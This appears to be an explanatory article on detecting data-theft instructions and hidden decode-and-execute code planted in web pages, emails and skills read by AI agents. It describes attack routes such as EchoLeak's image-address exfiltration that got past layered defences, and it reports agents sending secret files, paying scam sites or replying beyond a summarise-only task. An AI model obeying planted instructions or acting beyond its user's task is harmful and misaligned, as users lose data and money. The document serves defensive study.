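# Detecting Data-Theft Instructions and Hidden Code in Content Read by AI Agents

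## How planted instructions reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, fetch web pages, send messages or run commands on someone's behalf. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material, hoping that an agent will carry them out while working for someone else. The material may be a web page, an email, a document or a skill (an add-on package of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts). In direct prompt injection, the attacker submits the malicious text straight to the model.

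An attacker may plant instructions for the agent to send private data to an address its user never authorised, or to decode unreadable text and run or obey the result. A detector is any program that tries to recognise the planted text, or the behaviour it causes, in time to stop the harm.

### One harmless task, step by step

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). He also records a looser definition that OpenAI has used, in which an agent is a system that can work independently on behalf of the user. Willison's narrower definition is more useful here because planted instructions enter through the loop.

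Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web article, such as *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An ordinary program called the harness first assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model cannot open a web page itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request to fetch the article. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the input, labelled as tool output. The model then runs again on the whole input, which now includes several thousand words that the user did not write and has probably not read. Its next output may be the summary or another tool call, for instance to follow a link in the article.

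The page in this example opens with a note asking AI agents to treat the attacks described below it as educational and to avoid certain links. The advice is sensible, but it did not come from the user. If the agent skips a link because of the note, text written by a stranger has changed what the agent does, and a hostile instruction would reach the agent the same way. If the agent followed a hostile instruction and could also read files and send messages, its next tool calls could open a private document and post it elsewhere, even though the user only asked for a summary of a web page.

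### One stream of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's article all go into the same sequence. Developers mark the boundaries with role tags, which label one stretch as the user's words and another as tool output. They train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool output only as information.

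Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a careless program passes them to the database as if they were its own. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejects the comparison because language models have no inherent division between data and instructions. Inside a model, according to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Many developers assume that a fix similar to the one for SQL injection will work, Mitchell (2025) reported in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*.

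Role tags are supposed to supply the missing division. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well the tags do this. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in five different tags, so the probes could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied the probes to a short gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening.

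Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent when correctly tagged, 83 percent after the researchers removed every tag, and 85 percent when they wrapped the entire conversation in tags marking it as the user's words. The result depended on how the text sounded, and the tags made almost no difference.

The same measurement correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest. They also found evidence that the relationship is causal. When they rephrased attacks that imitated a trusted role, removing the imitation but keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

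Current models do not obey every instruction they read. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a plain planted command. Most of the models sent the file away in 0 to 2 percent of trials, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26 percent. Researchers disagree about what such low figures prove. A model might resist because it correctly registers the command as tool output, in which case it should resist any phrasing, or because training has taught it what common attacks look like. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation, and point out that human testers routinely reach success rates near 100 percent against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a model can miss attacks with unfamiliar wording, much as a list of known phrases would, so a separate detector is worth having.

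### What data theft requires

An agent that obeys a stranger is not necessarily in a position to leak anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together make theft possible:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off.

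Stealing data through planted instructions requires an agent that reads hostile content, has access to secrets, and can send data out. An agent that has secrets but cannot send them out can still misuse them locally.

The conditions are easier to meet than they look. An email tool can meet the first two by itself, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Loading an image or fetching a page is enough for the third, because the requested address can contain stolen text. The summarising agent described above therefore meets two of the conditions before anyone connects it to private files. Willison's example of a tool that met all three was a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could read private repositories as well as public issues, which any outsider may file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private repositories'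 contents.

Willison's list of products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and includes Slack, Google Bard and Amazon Q. The three conditions cover only theft. An agent with the right tool can follow planted instructions to spend money or delete files even if it has no access to private data.

### Where a detector can stand

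A detector can run at three points in the agent's loop. It can scan the text of a fetched page before the harness passes it to the model, examine each tool call the model requests before the harness carries it out, and inspect outgoing data and its destination before the agent sends it.

Scanning incoming text stops an attack earliest, but the scanner can use only the text itself as evidence. Unit 42's article contains a lot of material that resembles an attack, yet a security team would have good reason to want it summarised. Checking the agent's proposed action provides firmer evidence, such as an attempt to open a file of passwords when the user asked for a summary. Checking outgoing data can work however the attacker phrased the request, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a database, because no data leaves. Vendors have mostly relied on blocking outgoing data. Willison observed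 that they promptly fixed almost all the leaks on that list, usually by closing the channel that let data escape.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported advice from the security company Barracuda that combines all of these positions. Barracuda recommended stripping hidden elements from incoming content and looking for language that tries to override instructions, requiring human approval for payments and changes to vendor details, and validating outputs. It added that no single control would stop every variation.

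The same counts describe a detector's performance wherever it is placed. In a made-up example, a tester gives a detector 1,000 passages, 100 of which contain a real attack.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless passages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags, is 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, is 90 of 135, or about 67 percent. The false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the detector flags, is 45 of 900, or 5 percent.

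One of these figures alone is little help in judging a detector, since a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall and be useless. When a vendor advertises that its product captures "95% of attacks", it is reporting recall, and Willison regards 95 percent as a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can send a hundred differently worded emails needs only one to get through. Recall also depends on which attacks the tester chose, so a detector that scored well on last year's collection may do worse on new attacks.

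### What Unit 42 found on live websites

Most early evidence about indirect prompt injection came from researchers who attacked systems to show that it was possible. Unit 42 looked for planted instructions on the public web, using data collected by its parent company's security products. It counted 22 distinct techniques for writing and placing the instructions, and sorted the attempts by apparent intent on a four-level scale. Google has also searched for planted instructions, in a repository of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

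Low severity covers pranks and self-protection, such as making an agent produce nonsense or keeping automated readers away from a site's content. One page contained an instruction to repeat the same word millions of times. Medium severity covers attempts to steer a judgement where no money is directly at stake. For example, a personal website carried hidden text telling hiring software to rate its owner highly. High severity covers fraud, including unauthorised payments and attempts to push phishing sites up the rankings. Critical severity covers destroying data, crashing systems and leaking confidential information. In Unit 42's example of a leak attempt, an instruction to reveal a company's contact details was visible in the footer of a personal site.

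The most common intent was causing irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 percent). The largest share of the planted text, 37.8 percent, was ordinary visible writing, which a detector that looked only for hidden text would have missed.

The scale rates each attempt by its intended effect, and Unit 42 adopted it partly because defenders can seldom see which attempts work. The 14.2 percent figure for data destruction is therefore hard to interpret, since a one-line comment telling any agent that reads it to delete its database counts as critical whether the author was a saboteur or somebody annoyed by scrapers.

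A survey of web pages establishes only that planted instructions are present. For an attack to succeed, an agent must also visit the page, the harness must pass along the planted text, the model must act on it, the agent must have a suitable tool, and no check may intervene. Unit 42's most elaborate case, which it first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page held 24 separate injection attempts aimed at automated ad reviewers. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad-checking system in actual use.

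### Criminal use in the second half of 2026

Reports from the summer and autumn of 2026 are strong evidence that criminals are interested in planting instructions for AI agents, but much weaker evidence that anyone has lost money as a result.

The security company Zscaler described two live campaigns in early July. In the first, according to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a website posed as documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text on the site presented a payment of about three dollars as a routine step in getting a licence key. Zscaler linked the same operator to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. It then built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real funds and no spending limit. The agent made the payment when running on four of the models.

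The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* also noted the mismatch. Yet the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists financial losses as a result of the campaigns. Zscaler's findings do not support that claim. They show that the site could trick a minority of models under permissive conditions.

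The second campaign, which was less successful, used a fake copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with hidden text that described the copy as genuine. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone.

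Criminals can also buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. *Notes from Underground*, published in 2026 by the security company Proofpoint, described such tools on closed forums at prices from about $150 a month. Some of the samples were designed to steal data. Calendar invitations pose a problem for defenders because they can appear in a victim's calendar before the victim accepts them, and an assistant may then summarise them unprompted. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not yet seen injection by email used regularly or at large scale.

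By October, Barracuda had analysed a phishing campaign, Mascellino reported. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the message, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widely the email had circulated.

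## What makes a passage an exfiltration instruction

Ordinary documents are full of requests to send things to people. A passage counts as an exfiltration instruction only if it meets four conditions at once:

- it contains a request that the agent could carry out;
- the request concerns private data;
- the data would go to a destination outside the user's control;
- the user's task gives no authority for the transfer.

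A reader who knows the agent's capabilities can look for the request, the data and the destination in the passage itself. But whether the request is authorized depends on what the user asked for, so the same passage can be an attack during one task and a useful instruction during another.

An exfiltration instruction can be implied rather than stated as a command. For example, a remark that a colleague is still waiting for a file may be enough to make an agent send it.

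Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, written for the security company Trend Micro, lists the private data that attackers usually target: contact details, bank and card numbers, health records, trade secrets, access tokens and uploaded files. Past conversations and anything the user has told the system to remember are also at risk. A scanner can recognise a card number by its format, but not a strategic plan, which has no distinctive format.

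Whether a destination makes an instruction exfiltration depends on who can read the data sent there. An email address at an unknown company clearly counts, and so does a public code repository, even one the user owns. The destination is usually visible in the passage, though a reader may have to look up who controls it.

### Authority depends on the user's task

Some recent definitions of indirect prompt injection are based on authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it by the influence of outside content on an agent that the content's source has no legitimate authority to direct. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the attack as a way to bypass authorisation, since the agent carries out the attacker's order with the user's permissions. On this view, filtering out malicious text without changing the agent's permissions treats only a symptom.

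Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turned the idea into a formal test. They object to definitions that count every instruction from an outside source as an attack, because a recipe's oven temperature would then be in the same class as an order to email out all the user's data. In simplified notation, an agent takes an action *a* because of an instruction from a source *s*. The action is the result of an indirect prompt injection when

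*s* ∉ *S* and *H*(*a*, *o*) = 0.

Here *S* is the set of sources that the system has authenticated, such as the logged-in user, and *o* is the objective in the user's request. *H* equals 1 if the action serves that objective, given what the agent has done so far, and 0 otherwise. If the user asked for help cooking dinner and a recipe website makes the agent set the oven, the website is outside *S* but the action serves the objective, so *H* = 1 and there is no injection. If the user asked for a summary of customer emails and one email makes the agent send the customer list to a stranger, *H* = 0 and there is an injection.

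Nobody can compute *H* perfectly. Siu and colleagues present it as a specification of the information a defence would need, and suggest that a language model judge could approximate it.

An example from Siu and colleagues shows a gap in their test. A user tells an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. They call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But paying with the card serves the order, so *H* = 1 and their formula for injection does not cover the case. The formula can miss data theft for the same reason. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a tax return to an accountant, and a stranger's web page supplies a false address for the accountant. Sending the return serves the task, but the user never approved that address. A defender therefore has to check separately whether the data and the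 destination were authorized.

A detector needs the user's request as well as the suspect passage. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares the two and sorts inputs by whether they contain instructions that oppose the user's task, instructions that support it, or no instructions. In the paper's example of a supporting instruction, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns advice to simplify complex sentences. A detector that treats every instruction in tool output as hostile would flag that advice. Opposing and supporting instructions can also use similar wording, so a detector may not be able to tell them apart by the words alone.

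*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested how much the user's request matters. It started from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms concern the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may move. For an agent, those conditions are the authority the user has delegated.

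The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or merely welcomed an automatic reply. The researchers gave each email to an agent under two user requests, one for a summary and one that authorised replies. With authorisation, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B replied in more than 97 percent of cases, as it should have. When the user had asked only for a summary, the agent should not have replied at all, but it replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8 percent of the others. The claim of permission made little difference, and the agent often exceeded its task with or without it.

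Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails, without the user's request, to two of Meta's injection classifiers. They measured how often each classifier gave a higher score to an email that claimed permission than to one that did not. The classifiers reached 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would yield 0.5. Meta did not train them to find such claims. Another classifier could probably learn to find them, but it could not learn from the email whether a claim was true. The emails also asked only for acknowledgements, so the experiment measured respect for authority and not theft of secrets.

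### Four ordinary documents

The definition is easiest to judge on harmless documents that resemble attacks.

A software project's README, the file that explains how to install and use the program, may invite users to attach log files to bug reports. Logs can contain file paths, user names and sometimes access tokens, and anyone can read a public bug tracker, so both the data and the destination meet their conditions. If the user asked the agent to report a crash, attaching the log is part of the job, although the agent should remove any tokens first. If the user asked only for an installation and nothing went wrong, the invitation does not apply. But if the installation fails and the agent files a report unasked, it publishes private data without permission. The project's author meant no harm, but the four conditions leave out intent because a detector cannot observe it and the user loses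 the same data either way.

A clause in a lease that gives the landlord's address for notices is a much weaker candidate for an exfiltration instruction. It has a destination, but it names no private data, and it imposes a duty on a tenant who may never need to send a notice. An agent summarising the lease has nothing to send. If the user later tells the agent to give notice, the agent should use the address in the clause, even though the user didn't write it. A forged amendment with a different address would read just as naturally, and the agent could detect the forgery only by comparing the amendment with the signed copy.

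Suppose a memo, apparently from the finance department, tells staff to forward invoices to an outside auditor. It makes a request and specifies the data and the destination. An agent asked to summarise the memo should mention the request without acting on it. If the user asked the agent to deal with the memo, the agent is authorised to forward the invoices, provided the memo is genuine.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can settle cases such as an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse legitimate refunds, and an agent that believes them will pay fraudulent ones. The argument holds for an agent that cannot check the approval. If the agent can look it up in the company's records, the dilemma largely disappears, at least for claims that the company records.

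A support page may require a configuration file before anyone will investigate a fault. If the user told the agent to get help from the vendor, uploading the file is within the task, as long as the page really belongs to the vendor. Criminals build fake documentation sites, as Zscaler found. Even if the page is genuine, permission to send the file may not cover the passwords that configuration files often contain, so the agent should remove them or ask the user.

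Whether the memo and the support page are attacks depends on the user's task, so testers cannot label them correctly in a test collection that stores passages without tasks. Any recall or precision they calculate from such a collection depends on unstated assumptions about what users wanted.

### Cues and their harmless look-alikes

A scanner often has only the passage to work with, so it must rely on cues in its text. Each common cue also appears in harmless writing.

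| Cue | Why it is evidence | Harmless texts that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct address to an AI | Human readers have no use for it | Site owners' notes to crawlers and assistants; skills and other files written for agents |
| The name of a secret, such as a password, access token or key file | Most tasks do not require an agent to send one anywhere | Installation guides, account-recovery pages, security policies |
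| An unfamiliar outside address | Stolen data usually needs a destination | Contact details, notice clauses, download links, newsletter images |
| A request to keep the user uninformed | The agent works for the user, and a stranger seldom has a good reason to ask this | Plans for a surprise party, embargoed announcements, confidential personnel letters |

An article that quotes an attack in order to discuss it can contain all four cues.

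On the public web, text that directly addresses an AI is seldom part of an attempt to steal data, even though direct address looks like the most specific cue. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that, in a search of crawled pages, some site owners had left instructions for AI systems to change their tone, promote a business or stay away. One had asked for extra context in AI summaries, which Google considered benign because it served the site's readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) also lists site owners and contributors, along with adversaries, among the people who can embed instructions in web pages.

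Google found few attempts to steal data, and those were crude. The one it reproduced appeared to be a site author's experiment. The search began with well-known injection phrases and left out most social media, so it would have missed attempts with unusual wording or in places the crawler did not reach.

Names of secrets and outside addresses are poor evidence of an exfiltration instruction in technical documents. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, ran a set of scanners called LLM Guard on README files with and without planted instructions. A scanner that searched for the words "test", "hello", "world", "private" and "secret" flagged 70 percent of the harmless files. A scanner for personal details such as names and email addresses flagged 90 percent of them, and so did a scanner for program code. All three also flagged at least 90 percent of the files with planted instructions,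 so a flag from any of them did little to distinguish the two groups. LLM Guard's makers did not design these three scanners to find exfiltration instructions.

People did no better in the same study. Fifteen students and graduates, mostly with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three README files, and none of them identified a planted instruction. One objected to a sentence that reads like an ordinary invitation to email the project. The researchers had asked participants to improve the files' clarity and had not mentioned security, so the result shows what people notice when they aren't looking for attacks, as most README readers aren't, rather than what a security reviewer would find.

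A request to keep the user uninformed is probably the strongest of the four cues. The harmless examples in the table usually address a person and concern a third party, whereas an attacker wants the agent to hide something from its own user. A passage that combines such a request with the name of a secret and an outside address is far more suspicious than a passage with only one of these cues. But an attacker doesn't need to ask for secrecy if the user isn't watching, so the absence of such a request is only weak evidence that a passage is safe.

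### Addresses that software loads automatically

Data can leave without any instruction to send it. When a browser displays a page, it requests each image from its web address. That address can include extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read all of it. Newsletter publishers use this to count how many subscribers open an email.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes an attack in which planted text causes the assistant to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's address. When the user's browser displays the answer, it requests the image from the attacker's server and so delivers the data without the user clicking anything. Clickable links work similarly but require one click.

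Microsoft also describes a covert channel with no address. If an attacker can observe whether an agent has used a certain tool, the agent can leak one bit by using it or not.

An assistant with no tool for sending messages can still leak data through images, because the program that displays its answers can make web requests to load them. A defender therefore has to count that program among the agent's means of communication. A scanner that looks for words such as "send" or "upload" may miss instructions that use this route, since they may contain no such words.

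Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, by sending the victim an email. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the flaw, called EchoLeak, put internal emails, spreadsheets and chats at risk.

The press called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the attacker's email or follow a link. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the theft began only when the victim asked Copilot a question and Copilot consulted that email while answering.

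Microsoft already had protections at several stages. A classifier examined incoming content for injected instructions. Another mechanism removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. A content security policy limited the servers from which the browser could load material. The researchers got past all of them, so EchoLeak is evidence against judging a system by the number of its defences.

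GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both ratings reflect a serious loss of confidentiality that requires no action by the user. They differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and the database's analysts did not.

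Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found related problems in May. The whole repair took about five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman was very slow for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak showed that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The entry that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to the public record in June 2025 also lists no known exploitation.

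Public sources do not describe the repair itself, but Microsoft has explained its general approach. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier leak through images, the company blocked that route outright and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

A block of this kind, like an allow-list of approved destinations, has to cover every route, which is hard even for designers who have this attack in mind. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison records a 2026 case in which Ayush Paul found a hole in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Willison had admired the tool because it was designed to prevent this sort of leak.

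## What makes a passage a decode-and-execute payload

An attacker can try to hide an instruction from a scanner by putting it in an unreadable form and relying on the agent to restore it. Suppose a software package's setup notes contain a line of 400 seemingly random characters, followed by a request to decode the line and run the output. That passage has the three parts of a decode-and-execute payload: unreadable content, a step that makes it readable, and a step in which the agent runs the result as code or obeys it as an instruction.

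The definition doesn't consider what the hidden content does, so harmless software can fit it too. Until somebody decodes the line, a reader can't tell whether it deletes files or prints a greeting.

The three parts can be in different places. According to MITRE's *Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, malware may have its own decoder or use a utility already on the victim's machine. If it uses an existing utility, a scanner that reads only the attacker's file will not find the decoder.

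### Encoding, compression, encryption and obfuscation

Encoding uses a public rule to rewrite data in a different set of symbols. The best-known example, base64, turns every three bytes of data into four characters from a set of 64. Programmers use it to pass images and other binary files through systems that accept only text. Decoding requires no secret key, so a scanner can decode anything that an agent can.

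Compression shortens data by removing repetition. The result looks random, but the compression rules are public, so any scanner that recognises the format can expand it.

A scanner cannot read encrypted content without the key. The agent or its software needs the key too, so an attacker has to leave it where they can find it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages in public code registries, describes a JavaScript package called flatmap-stream that contained encrypted code. The key was the short description of another package, the real target. The malicious behaviour appeared only when the target used flatmap-stream, so a test of flatmap-stream alone would have missed it.

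Obfuscation makes a program hard to read without changing what it does, for instance by giving variables meaningless names or adding irrelevant instructions. A computer may be able to run obfuscated code without decoding it first. *CASCADE* (2025), a paper about Google's tool for reversing obfuscation, acknowledges that companies use obfuscation to protect proprietary algorithms.

Security writers often use "obfuscation" for all four methods. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* reports obfuscation in 49 percent of the malicious packages reviewed, most often as base64 or a similar encoding. The difference between the methods matters because a defender can decode base64 instantly but may have to find a key or watch the program run to learn what encrypted code does.

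### Code, plain language and remote scripts

If the hidden content is program code, an interpreter (a program that runs code) executes it as the last step. A scanner can look for the functions that pass text to an interpreter.

The hidden content may instead be an instruction in plain language. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that the operating system never executes such a payload. The agent carries it out by following instructions as usual. A language model can sometimes also do the decoding itself, so a scanner has no decoder or interpreter call to find. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) argues that decoding untrusted content should never by itself authorise an agent to act on it.

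A request to download a script and run it looks similar to a decode-and-execute payload, but the scanned text does not contain the harmful code in any form, so decoding cannot reveal it. Whoever controls the download address can serve a harmless script during a review and a malicious one afterwards, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers at Air Security demonstrated a plain-language version of this in June 2026, as Li and colleagues recount. They wrote a skill whose files were harmless but directed the agent to documentation at an outside address. A community repository reviewed and accepted the skill. The researchers then served malicious instructions from that address and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner tried on the skill reported it clean.

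The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills refer to outside instructions that could change in this way. Most of these skills' authors are presumably honest, and a marketplace that banned such references would lose about one skill in eight.

An attack can combine encoding with a download. Etteib and colleagues found a skill that posed as a coding assistant and asked users to install a "driver package". Its setup instructions included base64 text that decoded to a command to download and run a program from a fixed address. Decoding the text would give a scanner the command, which is good reason to block the skill, but not the program itself.

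### The link between decoding and acting

Veracode's *Analytics for Package Firewall* explains that Base64 decoding is common in software and that the serious risk comes from executing the decoded content. Programs also execute code for many good reasons. The evidence is much stronger when a scanner can show that a program runs the content it decoded.

When it first appeared, GuardDog, a free scanner for Python packages, had a rule for detecting decode-and-execute payloads. Datadog's *Finding malicious PyPI packages through static code analysis* (2022) describes how the rule used taint tracking, which marks data at its source and follows it through a program. The rule flagged programs in which a base64 string reached a function that executes text as code, but not those that only displayed the decoded string.

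This test easily rules out embedded images. Many web pages contain small pictures as base64 text, which the browser decodes and draws but doesn't run. A picture can still show written instructions to an agent that looks at it, but a picture stored as an ordinary file poses the same danger.

Login tokens are slightly harder to classify because the server acts on what it decodes. Many websites keep a user logged in with a token that contains encoded text. The server decodes the token, checks its signature and reads the user's identity and permissions. It then chooses only among actions that its programmers already provided. The token supplies data and no new commands, so a rule that checks for execution will correctly ignore it.

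A test for unreadable content that is decoded and then executed also flags ordinary compressed code. Web servers routinely compress scripts before sending them, and the browser expands each script and runs it. Developers also bundle many source files into one, which *CASHEWS* (2026) describes as a common part of JavaScript development. Bundled code is hard to read but usually needs no decoding.

Ordinary installers can also decode and run hidden code. Most of get-pip.py, a script that installs pip, the program used to install most Python packages, is a block of unreadable text. In the copy hosted by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, a comment acknowledges that readers may find the block suspicious and explains that it is a complete copy of pip in a zip file, encoded in base85 (a denser relative of base64). When a user runs the script, it decodes the block, saves the zip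 file in a temporary folder and loads pip from there.

Pip's documentation once asked users to inspect this file for malevolence before running it. Lightrun's *installation instructions tell the user to inspect an encoded blob for malevolence* records one user's objection that the file was mainly an encoded blob. The friendly comment is no evidence either way, since an attacker could write the same one. A defender can determine whether the block is malicious by decoding it without running it and comparing the result with the official release of pip. The user's task also matters, because an agent has a reason to run the script if it was asked to install pip but not if it was asked to summarise a recipe.

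A link between decoding and execution is therefore a strong reason to investigate a passage, but not proof of an attack. Decoding or execution alone is much weaker evidence. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) found that rules for detecting programs started during installation matched harmless packages about as often as malicious ones. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a harmless and a malicious package that both use base64, and three leading scanners wrongly flagged the harmless one. GuardDog was one of the three, but it has many rules, and the error may not have come from the one that checks whether base64-decoded content is executed.

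GuardDog's makers changed their approach after finding that their old rules fitted particular examples of malware too closely, according to Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026). The new version treats a capability such as network access as neutral in itself. It looks for places in the code where a capability appears alongside a sign of malice, such as a routine for undoing obfuscation.

### Entropy, and why a random-looking string proves little

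A scanner can look for unreadable content without knowing how to decode it. Most do this by measuring Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 and which captures how evenly a string uses its symbols:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the *i*-th symbol, and *H* is in bits per character. In the word "letter", *e* and *t* each make up a third of the characters, and *l* and *r* each make up a sixth. The entropy is 2 × ⅓ × log₂ 3 + 2 × ⅙ × log₂ 6, or about 1.9 bits per character.

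Entropy is highest when a string uses every available symbol equally often, when it equals log₂ of the number of symbols. The maximum is 6 bits per character for base64's 64 symbols and 4.7 for the 26 letters of English, but English text comes to about 4 because writers use *e* far more often than *z*.

| Long string | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Letters of an English article | about 4 |
| The same article in base64 | clearly below 6 |
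| A photograph in base64 | close to 6 |
| A series of random access keys in base64 | close to 6 |
| A compressed malicious program in base64 | close to 6 |

The article in base64 stays below the maximum because encoding preserves the regularities of the original. For example, when a group of three bytes begins with a lower-case letter, the first base64 character can only be one of seven. Compression removes most such regularities, and common photograph formats are already compressed. Access keys have no such regularities because a predictable key would be useless. The formula can therefore distinguish prose from noise, but it cannot distinguish the last three rows of the table from one another, so it cannot tell a photograph from an attack.

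Length also limits a string's measured entropy. A string of 40 characters has at most 40 different symbols, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, however random it is. A scanner that applies one entropy threshold to strings of every length and alphabet will make avoidable mistakes.

### Skills combine instructions with code

Skills are well suited to decode-and-execute payloads because a single folder holds both plain-language instructions and runnable scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Community marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones do not require a security review.

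Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that an agent loads a skill in stages. The names and descriptions of all installed skills enter the model's input at startup, using about 100 tokens per skill. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the rest of that SKILL.md. It opens other files only if it needs them. It can run a script without reading the code, in which case only the output reaches the model.

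That last arrangement saves tokens, but a model may run a decode-and-execute payload without ever seeing it. A separate scanner has to read the scripts as well as the instructions. It should also check the short description carefully, because that text reaches the model even if nobody uses the skill.

The damage a skill can do depends on where it runs. Skills on Anthropic's API run in a container with no network access, so a request to fetch a remote script would fail. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Anthropic advises people to use skills only from sources they trust, to check every bundled file, and to treat using a skill like installing software.

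Instructions in a web page are at least a weak sign that something is wrong, but they are no sign of it in a skill, which consists of instructions from a stranger. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and two of them reviewed 359 that their detector had flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious, 82 of which posed as ordinary tools. Thirty-five of those 82 mainly stole credentials, and 34 were malicious installers, some with base64 in the setup step. Even specialists find skills hard to judge, and 121 of the 359 cases remained in dispute. The 27 confirmed false alarms included test files for programs that search for leaked secrets, which deliberately contained fake credentials.

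### SkillsMetric's five stages

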